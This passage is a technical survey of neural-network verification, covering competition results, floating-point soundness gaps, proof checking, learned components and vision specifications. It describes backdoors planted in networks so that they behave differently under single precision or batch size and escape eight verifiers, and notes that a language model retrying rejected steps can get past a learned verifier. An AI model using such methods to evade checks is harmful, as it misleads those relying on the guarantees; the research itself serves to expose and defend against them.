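| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
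| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN also won in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The surprise was Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It came within 3% of the winner's score and had no answers marked wrong.

The penalty is limited because a negative total on a benchmark counts as 0. NeuralSAT had 86 answers marked wrong on one benchmark but lost at most 100 points, and it still finished fourth. The last column also combines different kinds of failure. Agate's invalid counterexamples, which its developer attributes to a last-minute bug, are less dangerous than false proofs.

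α,β-CROWN solved 94% of all problems, but nearly a third of them concern small networks that classify sentences. The benchmarks for image classifiers are harder. The table gives the number of problems solved, whether by proof or by counterexample.

| Benchmark | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), residual networks | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 | 137 |
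| TinyImageNet, residual network | 200 | 177 | 178 | 110 | 136 |
| Certifiably trained networks | 60 | 38 | 33 | 16 | 20 |
| VGG-16 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 | 63 |

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million weights. It proved only 123 of 200 properties at a radius of 1/255 for two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights each. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, but this comparison is unfair because the benchmarks also differed in other ways. Some of the VGG-16 properties allowed only one pixel to change, which probably left few neurons undecided. Tools also had an average of 20 minutes for each VGG-16 property, compared with 100 seconds for each transformer property. The designers of the transformer benchmark had also removed every property that a simple CROWN-style bound could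 prove.

ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties, far more than any other tool, but this result needs independent confirmation. The benchmark is unsuited to testing it because its designers removed the images for which an attack succeeded, and they warn that the rest may not expose unsound verifiers. On another benchmark, ACT gave wrong answers for seven of the eight properties with a known violation.

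### What a complete check costs

The certifiably trained networks in the competition came from a larger experiment. Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on each one for 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out without a verdict, using almost 35 days of computation in total.

| Dataset and radius | Standard network, timeouts | Wider network, timeouts |
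|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 658 (6.58%) | 1,433 (14.33%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 134 (1.34%) | 132 (1.32%) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 236 (2.36%) | 401 (4.01%) |

At radius 2/255, widening the CIFAR-10 network raised its ordinary accuracy by nearly two points, but its certified accuracy fell from 66.04% to 60.28%. Enough verification runs timed out to account for the whole drop, so the wider network may be just as robust but harder to verify. Few runs timed out at 8/255, which fits the finding that training at a large radius makes even simple bounds nearly exact.

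For the competition, Kaulen chose ten images per network, three of which had timed out in his own run. Only four tools proved any of these properties.

### When a proved property is false

The competition can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but it has no direct way to check a report of "proved". It marks such a report wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false report can go unnoticed when every attack fails.

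Benchmarks with known answers close part of this gap. One encodes 100 random 3-SAT puzzles, half of them solvable, as ReLU networks, using the kind of construction used to prove that verification is NP-complete. Another is a competition version of SoundnessBench, Zhou and colleagues' collection with planted counterexamples. On its 60 problems, α,β-CROWN solved 59 and had one answer marked wrong, while NeuralSAT had eight marked wrong. Vibecheck solved 53 and had none marked wrong.

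Even a bug-free verifier can give a false guarantee, because most proofs ignore that the deployed network rounds after every floating-point operation. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. In double precision, the result is 1. Reordering the sum as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched systematically for inputs that contradict a complete verifier's robustness results, and found them for a pretrained network, starting from synthetic images. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found violations within the certified radius of unaltered test images.

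An attacker who supplies the network can do much more. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network that exploited numerical errors in the verifier's optimization software. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid a backdoor that depends on how the network is run. They added a neuron that computes a sum like the one above and connected it so that an unexpected result changes the predictions. One MNIST network had 98.11% accuracy in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. In another, reducing the number of images processed at once from ten to one on the same graphics card triggered the backdoor, because it changed the order of the additions.

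Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, and all of them missed the precision backdoor. Even carefully rounded interval bounds are guaranteed to contain the deployed result only if the verifier adds the numbers in a suitable order. If the deployment always uses one known order and precision, bounds that follow the same steps are sound, but ordinary parallel hardware often doesn't guarantee this.

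How much this matters depends on who controls the weights, as Murray (2026) shows in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. He tested a certifier that calculates in exact fractions and whose code had been formally verified. Like the SortNet certificate, it compares the winning class's lead with the most that the scores can change. For three normally trained networks, he found counterexamples only at radii of about two millionths or less, and none for test images at the usual radii.

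He then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but the large numbers magnify the rounding errors. The network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier still approved 9,549 test images, 24 of them falsely. The same manipulation on CIFAR-10 made at least 7.9% of the certificates false.

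To fix this, Murray computes a separate limit on how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the perturbation set, and requires the lead to be large enough to cover that too. His certifier rejected every certificate that a counterexample had refuted, and still took only milliseconds per image. It handles only fully connected networks, and on CIFAR-10 the stricter test also rejected a noticeable share of the valid certificates.

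The most literal approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. General-purpose software verifiers are not ready for this, judging by *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). In its basic configuration, ESBMC solved 162 of 912 tasks, all correctly, and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC solved 371 but reported 121 violations that did not exist.

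### Checking the proof instead of the verifier

Verifiers are large programs built for speed, so proving them correct is usually impractical. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes an alternative, in which the verifier outputs a proof that a much smaller program can check. Only the smaller program has to be trustworthy, so it matters less whether a person or a coding agent wrote the verifier.

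The proof is a tree that records every split. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that each finished case has a list of multipliers showing that its constraints contradict each other. The example network needs one split, which gives two cases, and a violation in either would need f > 0. When x ≤ 0, the network computes f = x − 0.5, and adding x ≤ 0 with multiplier 1 gives f ≤ −0.5, which is a contradiction. When x ≥ 0, f is always −0.5, which is also a contradiction. Checking this proof takes a few additions, regardless of how long it took to find.

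*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the proof tree may grow exponentially with the number of neurons, which can be a problem for larger networks. The verifier Marabou already produces such proofs, but its own checker also uses floating-point arithmetic. An exact checker would avoid rounding errors in the check, but its result would still apply only to the real-number network unless the proof also covered the network's rounding.

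The competition tightened its rules for counterexamples in 2026. Earlier editions let an input break the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for "refuting" it. Now the input must stay exactly within those limits, and the organizers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output clearly violates the property, the counterexample counts against any tool that reported a proof. If the output violates it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample gets full points, but the others lose none. Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term goal of requiring any tool that reports "proved" to supply evidence that others can check.

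## Which parts of a verifier can be learned

A neural network can help find a proof without making the proof less valid. PVT relied on this in 2018, since its learned multipliers could make a bound looser but not false. Researchers have since put learned components into other parts of verification, and how much these must be trusted depends on what happens when they are wrong. A bad hint inside a sound procedure only makes the procedure slower or its bound looser. A learned certificate is a function meant to show that a system stays safe, and a conventional verifier checks it and rejects it if it is wrong. But if a network itself decides whether a property holds, its mistake can lead to a false guarantee.

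### Learning where to split

A branch-and-bound verifier has to choose which undecided ReLU to split next, and a poor choice can greatly increase the number of subproblems. Suppose we add the term 0.01 · ReLU(v) to the example network f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) − 1.5, where v is a second input between −1 and 1. With the slope α fixed at 0, the linear bound on f is 0.51. Splitting on ReLU(x) lowers it to −0.49 in both cases, which completes the proof. Splitting on ReLU(v) gives bounds of 0.50 and 0.51, so the verifier has two problems about as hard as the original. With 20 such irrelevant neurons, splitting on them first would create about a million subproblems.

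None of this can produce a false proof, because the "on" and "off" cases together cover every input, whichever neuron the verifier picks. *Fast and Complete* (2020) points out that branch and bound is sound as long as the bounds for each case are sound.

Strong branching tries a split on every candidate, computes the resulting bounds and keeps the best split. It needs few splits, but choosing each one takes far too long. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, trained a second network to imitate strong branching. They used a graph neural network, which keeps a list of numbers for each node of a graph and repeatedly updates it from the neighbouring nodes. The graph is the network being verified, with its neurons as nodes and its weights on the edges. The updates use information such as each neuron's current limits, and run forward and backward through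 the layers, much as in PVT's backward-forward verifier. A scoring function then ranks the undecided ReLUs.

On several convolutional networks, Lu and Kumar's learned branching model roughly halved the number of branches and the verification time compared with the best hand-designed rule at the time. The model applies the same update rules to every node, so it also works on networks of other sizes. They trained it on small networks and easy properties, and it did about as well on larger networks and harder properties. They fine-tuned it during a run when its choices turned out badly.

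Even so, the leading verifier still uses a hand-designed rule, filtered smart branching. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes this rule as mimicking strong branching on a shortlist. It selects a few candidates with a quick score, then computes a bound for each to choose between them. This probably removed much of the reason to learn an imitation of strong branching. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, call filtered smart branching the state of the art in α,β-CROWN. They object that learned rules need training in advance and are usually tied to the kind of problem they were trained on. Lu and Kumar's results answer the second objection only for changes in size and difficulty. Davis and colleagues solved up to 57% more problems without any learning, by simulating two successive splits near the top of the search tree. They suggest that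 a learned rule could still choose the shortlist.

Learning makes more sense when a verifier faces many questions about one network. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, used reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewards and penalties, to choose splits inside the verifier Marabou. The penalty for a split arrives once the verifier has settled everything below it:

penalty = splits actually made / (2^k − 1)

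k is the number of undecided ReLUs at that point, and 2^k − 1 is the largest number of splits that could follow. With ten undecided ReLUs, the penalty for finishing after 31 splits is 31/1,023, or about 0.03. With 50, the penalty for even a million splits would be only about a billionth, so it gives little information about choices near the top of a large tree. In the experiments, one of Marabou's own rules determined the splits on the first three levels. Agents trained from scratch brought no benefit, so Swisa and Katz first trained agents to imitate existing rules.

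The method was tested on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with 180 safety questions and 3,000 robustness questions. Training used about 5% of the questions and took two hours per set. The agent answered more questions than Marabou's built-in rules and reduced the average time by 5.88% to 56.20%, depending on the comparison. These networks are far smaller than vision networks, so it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to those.

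### Predicting bounds that are valid by design

The recent method most similar to PVT is for graphical models rather than neural networks. A graphical model scores each combination of values of many discrete variables by summing entries from small tables, each covering a few variables, and this score determines the combination's probability. Finding the most probable combination is a common task and is NP-hard in general. *Neural Dual Bounds* (Vyas, Malhotra et al., 2026) trains a network to predict upper bounds on the score of the most probable combination.

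The simplest upper bound adds up the maximum of each table separately. Suppose two tables share one variable s:

| | s = 0 | s = 1 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Table B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The separate maxima add up to 5, although the true maximum is 3, because table A uses s = 0 while table B uses s = 1. A "message" between the tables can fix this by adding a number to one table's entry and subtracting it from the other's. Moving 2 points from B to A at s = 1 makes the maxima 3 and 0, so the bound becomes exact. Moving 2 points from A to B at s = 1 instead makes the maxima 3 and 4, so the bound is 7, which is loose but still valid. Messages leave the column sums unchanged, so they can't lower the bound below the true maximum.

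The network outputs one number for each message entry, and a fixed matrix adds it on one side and subtracts it on the other, so the bound is valid even if the network's weights are random or chosen maliciously. According to Vyas and colleagues, this is the first learned predictor of such bounds for graphical models to have an architecture that guarantees validity. PVT applied the same principle to neural networks eight years earlier.

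Training needs no solved examples because it minimizes the bound directly, replacing each maximum with a smooth function that is never smaller than it. On one Bayesian network (a graphical model built from conditional probabilities), in 94% of cases this gave a better bound than starting with all messages set to zero. A network trained to copy the messages of a standard optimizer did so in 72% of cases, because it sometimes overshot.

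The predicted messages mainly serve as a starting point for that optimizer, which improves them step by step. One prediction takes less than half a millisecond on an ordinary processor, while one pass of the optimizer takes 1.6 to 131 milliseconds. Vyas and colleagues measured the remaining gap to the best bound that any messages could give. The learned start reduced the average gap after ten passes from 1.88 to 0.38 for one image-segmentation model, and from 0.53 to 0.30 for one Bayesian network. It made almost no difference on most grid-shaped models. In the main results for this task, the largest improvement after ten passes was about fivefold, although the abstract describes gaps that are "orders of magnitude tighter".

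A harder task adds constraints, which turn each problem into a series of 100 related ones. Here the obvious rival needs no learning, because the optimizer can start from its solution to the previous problem. Vyas and colleagues compared this with a network that they kept retraining along the way. These are the average gaps after ten passes, with two constraints:

| Model | Start from zero | Reuse previous solution | Retrained network |
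|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network BN_12 | 0.622 | 0.082 | 0.097 |
| Bayesian network BN_9 | 0.179 | 0.028 | 0.021 |
| Segmentation model Seg_14 | 0.828 | 9.49 | 0.083 |
| Grid model Grids_28 | 82.68 | 1,019.27 | 52.97 |

On the Bayesian networks, successive solutions are close together, and reusing the last one did about as well as the neural network. On the other two families, Vyas and colleagues report that the neural network did better than reuse by one to two orders of magnitude, but reuse did much worse there than starting from zero. Compared with starting from zero, the neural network's gain is about tenfold for Seg_14 and less than twofold for Grids_28.

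The method also needs a new network for each graph. Its advantage shrinks as the optimizer runs, because both starting points lead to the same optimum. It therefore suits searches that need many quick bounds on one model, such as branch and bound.

### Certificates that a verifier checks

The function that a verifier checks can also be learned. In control engineering, a Lyapunov function assigns each state of a system a number that falls over time until the system reaches its target, which proves that the system settles there. A safety certificate marks out a set of states from which the system never breaks a rule. Engineers used to construct such functions by hand. A neural network can learn them from examples, but a learned function is a proof only after it has been checked for every state.

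Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, built a tool called cersyve for this. Let h(x) ≤ 0 mean that state x obeys the safety rule, and let F(x) be the next state under a given controller. The network V claims that every state with V(x) ≤ 0 is safe forever. This follows from two conditions on all states x:

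if V(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0

if V(x) ≤ 0, then V(F(x)) ≤ 0

The first condition means that every state in the set obeys the rule, and the second means that the system cannot leave the set in one step. Together they imply that a system that starts in the set will obey the rule after any number of steps.

A system with one variable shows what can go wrong. Let the next state be F(x) = 2x − u, where the controller sets u to the value between −1 and 1 closest to 2x, and let the rule be |x| ≤ 3. At x = 2 the system satisfies the rule, but it moves to 3 and then to 5, which breaks it. The states that stay safe forever are those with |x| ≤ 1. If a network learns V(x) = |x| − 1.2, its set is slightly too large, because it contains x = 1.15 but not the next state, 1.3. V(x) = |x| − 1 is correct. V(x) = |x| − 0.5 also satisfies both conditions, but covers only half of the safe states.

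Cersyve's training loop has four steps:

1. Train V on randomly chosen states to approximate the worst value of h along the path from each state. The resulting set is usually invalid.
2. Search for counterexamples with a gradient-based attack, a thousand starting points at a time.
3. Retrain V on the counterexamples, and repeat the search until it stops finding any.
4. Run an exact verifier over the entire state space. If it finds a counterexample, add it to the training data and return to step 2. If it proves that none exists, stop.

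The exact verifier treats V, the controller and the system's motion as one ReLU network and searches for a state with V(x) ≤ 0 and V(F(x)) ≥ 0. It runs a similar check on the first condition. Retraining tends to raise V everywhere, which shrinks the set, because a smaller set is easier to make valid. The verifier cannot prevent this, since even a useless empty set satisfies both conditions. Yang and colleagues counteract the shrinking with a penalty that pulls a state into the set if the state obeys the rule and its next state is already inside.

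The loop succeeded on all nine control tasks they tried, which had between two and six state variables. Four of them show the range of results:

| Task | State variables | Retraining | Exact checks | Final proof | Safe states covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 28.5 s | 1 | 0.5 s | 94.0% |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 83.3 s | 1 | 171.5 s | 40.4% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 333.7 s | 2 | 311.9 s | 87.2% |
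| Robot arm | 6 | 853.8 s | 15 | 5.5 s | 40.3% |

For the robot arm, the certificate failed the exact check 14 times after the attack had stopped finding counterexamples. Stopping at step 3 would have left an invalid certificate that looked valid. Other researchers had used an unverified certificate of this kind as a safeguard on a real robot dog. Yang and colleagues found a starting state that the certificate classified as safe, but the robot broke the safety rule when it started there.

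Their own proofs also have a gap. Where a task's motion or safety rule was not linear, they replaced it with a small neural network fitted to data, so the proof is about the fitted network and not the original equations. *Neural Abstractions* (2023) shows how to close this gap with a similar loop, in which a verifier must confirm that the fitted model soundly over-approximates the original. Success is not guaranteed either, because the set may disappear or the exact check may take too long. The networks in these proofs were also tiny, with two hidden layers of 16 or 32 neurons each.

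The general scheme, in which a learner proposes candidates and a verifier returns counterexamples, comes from program synthesis. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier unintuitive, but reports that it works on many different problems. The scheme can also train the controller. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) trains a controller and its certificate together until Marabou finds no more counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues describe the 2026 verification competition, which included cersyve's certificates and a set of Lyapunov problems for a simulated quadrotor.

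Some methods, such as *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025), learn certificates from data and give a probabilistic guarantee instead of an exact check. Perception contracts, which describe the estimates that a camera system may return in each true state, can also lack an exact check when they are learned from data.

### When the network gives the verdict

When a network learns splits and messages, fixed arithmetic still computes the bound. When it learns a certificate, an exact verifier checks that certificate at every state. In either case, replacing the trained network with random numbers would make the results useless, but not false. A learned verdict can be false, and the best one can hope for is a statement about how often it is wrong.

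Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, worked out what such statements require. Their verifier takes a problem and a step-by-step solution in ordinary language, like those language models write, and outputs "yes" or "no" for each step. It learns from solutions in which the first faulty step, if any, is marked.

Suppose the learner chooses from a finite collection H of possible verifiers and picks one that makes no mistake on m training examples. A verifier that errs on at least a share ε of all solutions passes m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Adding this up over the whole collection shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen verifier errs on less than a share ε if

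m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln (1/δ))

About 7,600 examples are enough for 2¹⁰⁰ possible verifiers, an error rate of 1% and a 0.1% risk of an unlucky sample. For infinite collections, the VC dimension, a measure of their flexibility, replaces ln |H|, and the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the solutions' length.

This guarantee is easy to get, but it rests on strong assumptions. The examples must be independent and come from the same source as the later solutions, and some verifier in the collection must be perfect. The first assumption fails as soon as a language model uses the feedback. If the model is told that step 5 is wrong, it will try another step 5, and the new solution no longer comes from the original source. If each wrong attempt had an independent 1% chance of passing, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 passed.

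Balcan and colleagues therefore also study a stricter goal in which, for most problems, the verifier must reject every faulty solution, however the model arrived at it. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees all of them, the formula above still holds, with m now the number of problems. If the set of possible steps is finite, the learner can construct the faulty examples itself by listing every wrong step that departs from a correct solution. But the resulting verifier also rejects valid solutions that its reference source would not produce.

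If each problem has many correct solutions and the learner sees one of them at random, it can keep every verifier that accepts all the examples, and accept a new solution only when all of these verifiers accept it. The perfect verifier is among them by assumption, so the learner never accepts a faulty solution. However, the number of examples needed to accept most correct solutions grows with the number of candidate verifiers, |H|, instead of its logarithm. For 2¹⁰⁰ verifiers, that is more than 10³⁰.

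Balcan and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in general. Suppose all possible solutions are divided into |H| groups, and each of the |H| verifiers rejects a different group. Until the learner has seen a correct solution from a group, the correct verifier might be the one that rejects that group, so the learner has to see examples from a large share of the groups. Collections of verifiers with more structure need fewer examples. If each verifier allows a different subset of n axioms, there are 2ⁿ verifiers, but a number of examples proportional to n is enough.

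Even the method that never accepts a faulty solution depends on the collection containing a perfect verifier, and there is no evident way to confirm that for reasoning in ordinary language. A proof written in a formal language such as Lean avoids the problem because a conventional program checks every step. The language model that wrote the proof has the same role as the network in cersyve's loop, and its mistakes lead to rejected proofs rather than the acceptance of false ones.

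## Stating what a vision network must do

Nobody can write a formula over pixel values that is true for exactly the images that contain a pedestrian. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) point out that the same difficulty affects driving rules, such as requiring a car to slow down as soon as a stop sign appears in front of it.

A vision network learns its behaviour from data instead of following an engineer's specification, so in practice engineers often rely on tests with held-out images to assure it, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026). Such tests aren't enough for DO-178C, the standard for software on commercial aircraft, which treats testing as only one part of verification because tests can't show that errors are absent.

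A local robustness proof takes the correct answer from the image's label, so if the label is wrong, the proof can certify a wrong answer. Suppose a photograph shows an 80 km/h sign, but its label is "60" and the network also answers "60". If a verifier proves that the network keeps this answer under every small change to the pixels, the image counts towards certified accuracy. The label must also stay correct throughout the perturbation set. A handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a specification that required "6" at every angle would require the network to misclassify the 9.

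New scenes come without labels, so a verifier can prove that small changes to a new photograph leave the prediction the same, but not that the prediction is right. Most researchers have kept the labelled images and widened the perturbation sets around them to include changes that a real camera would encounter.

### Rotation, scaling and brightness

A pixel radius is a poor description of movement. If a black image has one white pixel and the picture shifts sideways by one pixel, two values change by 1, the whole pixel range. A radius large enough to cover this shift would also cover every other image of that size. It makes more sense to define the set by the movement itself, for example as all the images produced by rotating a photograph by between −10° and 10°.

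To compute one pixel of the rotated image, software rotates the pixel's position back into the original photograph. The position usually falls between four pixels, so the software takes a weighted average of their values, called bilinear interpolation. Each pixel value is then a function p(θ) of the angle θ, usually a curve with several bends. The simplest way to pass these curves to a verifier is to record each curve's lowest and highest values, which again encloses the image set in a box.

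The white pixel shows how bounding each pixel separately can make a proof fail. If it moves right by t, where t is between 0 and 1, interpolation gives its old position the value 1 − t and the neighbouring position the value t. Suppose the network's margin is the sum of these two values minus 0.5. The sum is always 1, so the margin is always 0.5. But each value taken separately ranges from 0 to 1, so the box also contains an image in which both are 0. No shift can produce that image, but its margin is −0.5, so the proof fails.

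One remedy is to split the range of t. On a piece of width w, bounding the two values separately shows that their sum is at least 1 − w, so three equal pieces are enough for a proof. The other is to keep t in the formulas, so that the verifier can add 1 − t and t, and t cancels.

DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses both remedies. For each pixel it finds one straight line below the curve and one above:

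A·θ + B ≤ p(θ) ≤ A′·θ + B′

The box is the special case in which both slopes are zero. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how DeepG finds the lower line:

1. Compute the pixel's value at a number of sample angles, and choose the line that stays below all of them with the smallest average gap. Between the samples, the curve may still dip below the line.
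2. Compute a limit L on how fast the gap can change as the angle changes.
3. Split the range into short pieces. On a piece of width w, the gap can't be smaller than its value at the midpoint minus L·w/2. If this is negative anywhere, lower the line by the largest shortfall.

For example, if the gap at a midpoint is 0.02, L is 6 per degree and the piece is 0.01° wide, the gap could be as low as 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01. Lowering the line by 0.01 makes it valid on that piece.

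DeepG is slow because it solves a separate linear program for each pixel and refines the pieces one at a time. Cohen and colleagues built Super-DeepG, which replaces both steps with formulas that a graphics card can evaluate for all pixels at once. They proved that the best line must touch at least one sample, so Super-DeepG only has to find the best slope through each sample and compare the results. The table gives results on the first 100 test images of each dataset, with times per image for Super-DeepG's fastest setting.

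| Change | Dataset | Correct when unaltered | Certified by DeepG | Certified by Super-DeepG | DeepG time | Super-DeepG time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 30° | MNIST | 98% | 98% | 98% | 210.72 s | 0.40 s |
| Rotation up to 10° | CIFAR-10 | 74% | 65% | 65% | 2,389.70 s | 1.90 s |
| Slight scaling | CIFAR-10 | 79% | 69% | 75% | 248.13 s | 0.20 s |
| Slight shearing | CIFAR-10 | 72% | 69% | 69% | 278.29 s | 0.18 s |

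Part of the speed-up comes from the hardware, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. The proofs show that every MNIST digit the network read correctly stays correct over the whole 60° range.

FGV, an interval-based tool, relies on splitting alone. On the CIFAR-10 network with rotations up to 10°, it certified 23% of the images with either one million or ten million pieces, while Super-DeepG certified 65% with only 20. In exact arithmetic, ever smaller pieces should keep improving the result, so rounding errors may explain why FGV did not improve. On another CIFAR-10 network, trained specifically for FGV's bounds, both tools certified 63% of the images in about a second per image. As with pixel changes, training can make a network fit loose bounds.

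A third tool, PWL, uses several line segments for each pixel instead of one. With pieces 6° wide, it certified 91% of the MNIST images, compared with 86% for Super-DeepG. But Super-DeepG reached 98% with pieces 1° wide and took 0.40 seconds per image, while PWL took 28.3 seconds.

Brightness and contrast are easier to handle than movement. A brightness change adds the same number to every pixel, and a contrast change multiplies every pixel by the same number. Both are linear, so a verifier can represent them exactly.

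### When the camera moves

Camera movement is harder to handle because nearby objects shift more than distant ones, and surfaces hidden in the original photograph come into view. In general, one photograph doesn't contain enough information to compute the next.

Flat scenes are an exception. Two views of a flat surface, such as a traffic sign or a runway, are related by an exact formula called a homography. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, used this to extend PWL to camera movement. If the camera only turns in place, the formula holds even for scenes that aren't flat. For a turn to the side (yaw) by an angle ψ, it simplifies along the horizontal direction to

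a₀ = f · tan(ψ + arctan(a/f))

Here f is the focal length in pixels, a is a pixel's horizontal distance from the image centre, and a₀ is the position in the original photograph that supplies its new value. With f = 50 and a turn of 5°, the pixel at the centre takes its value from 4.4 pixels away, and one 25 pixels to the right takes its value from 5.7 pixels away. A single angle therefore moves every pixel by a different amount.

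Durand and colleagues tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images from each of three datasets. The table gives the share of images they could certify for turns of up to 5°.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (turning up or down) | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 25% | 7% | 0% |

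They also certified none of the traffic signs for camera shifts of up to a metre in any direction. These figures probably understate the networks' robustness, because the line bounds still include images that no camera position produces and 178 of the traffic-sign checks ran out of time. Roll is the same as rotating the picture. Super-DeepG certified 98% of MNIST images for rotation over a much larger range, though on a different network and with the range split into small pieces. Durand and colleagues call splitting the usual remedy for large movements. Without it, the share of MNIST images they certified for yaw fell from 76% at 1° to 0% at 10°.

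Durand and colleagues also checked a classifier that helps a pilot decide whether to continue an approach by predicting whether the runway is visible. They certified 16% of its test images for shifts of up to 10 cm and only 1% for turns of up to 1°. An aircraft approaching at 50 metres per second covers 10 cm in two thousandths of a second. Its developers had not trained the classifier for robustness, which Durand and colleagues call for as a next step.

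No such formula exists for rooms full of objects, but a detailed three-dimensional scan can replace it. The MetaRoom benchmark contains small pictures of indoor objects in 20 classes. Its designers projected a dense cloud of scanned points into the camera over a range of positions and recorded each pixel's lowest and highest values. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in the 2026 competition proved 93 of the 100 properties and refuted six.

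However, the ranges are tiny, such as 0.00001 metres forward or back and 0.00025 degrees to either side. Covering a turn of one degree would take about 2,000 such ranges, each with its own proof. The properties also use a separate interval for each pixel, which discards the links between pixels, as in the white-pixel example, so a counterexample may be an image that the camera can't take from any position in the range.

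### Changes that a generator produces

Some changes, such as a different handwriting style or a wet road, have no formula. A generative model can learn them from examples. It takes a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and outputs an image. A verifier can treat the generative model and the classifier as one network whose inputs are the latent variables, and prove that the classifier's answer stays correct for all values of these variables in a given range.

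The competition's distribution-shift benchmark works this way. Its generator takes an MNIST digit and outputs slanted versions of it. The latent variables determine the kind and amount of slant. Six tools solved all 72 problems, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for 8. These problems are fairly easy for verifiers, perhaps because there are few latent variables and the images are small.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never learned a certain kind of slant, the proof doesn't cover it, and the verifier's output doesn't show the gap. The generator may also produce images unlike anything a person would write with a pen, and a counterexample among those is of little use.

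In another benchmark, a generator receives a distance and must output an image that matches it, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. Each property requires the two distances to agree closely for all latent values in a small range. The best tools proved 8 of 21 properties and refuted 12. Even a proof shows only that the two networks agree, since no real photograph is involved. The same weakness applies when researchers verify steering with a generator that turns a vehicle's position into a camera image.

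### From one label to boxes around objects

Traffic-sign recognition is hard to verify even though it needs only one label per image. The competition's benchmark uses networks whose weights are mostly restricted to −1 and 1, which saves memory and energy in a car. The best of them recognizes 96.45% of German test signs. The benchmark has 45 properties, covering three networks, three images per network and five radii per image. No tool proved any of the properties, and α,β-CROWN refuted 36. Nine images are a small sample, but high test accuracy evidently did little to make these networks robust.

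A vision network in a car or an aircraft must also locate objects. An object detector outputs many candidate boxes, each with four coordinates, a class and a confidence score. Its specification therefore has to define which boxes matter and how accurate they must be.

The competition's YOLO benchmark, named after a popular family of detectors, uses a much reduced version of YOLOv2. It divides a 52 × 52 colour image into a grid of 13 × 13 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, 845 in all. The property concerns an object that the network finds in the unaltered image:

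for every allowed x′, at least one box still predicts this object with a confidence above the threshold

The box can differ for each x′, so a counterexample must be an x′ for which every suitable box fails. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties, and no tool refuted any.

This property rules out only the complete loss of an object. It doesn't require the box to fit the object well, so a confident box may drift or grow until it is useless for steering. It also allows false detections, such as a pedestrian reported on an empty road, which might make a car brake sharply. It applies to the network's raw output, before non-maximum suppression, the usual clean-up step in which software deletes boxes that overlap a more confident one.

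*ROSAR* (2024), on detecting objects in sonar images, states a stricter property for a larger detector, YOLOX. Any allowed noise that pushes a predicted box's confidence below the threshold or changes its class violates the property. Verifying a detector of realistic size was infeasible in most cases with limited resources, so the researchers only searched for violations by attacking the network.

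### Proving that a box still fits

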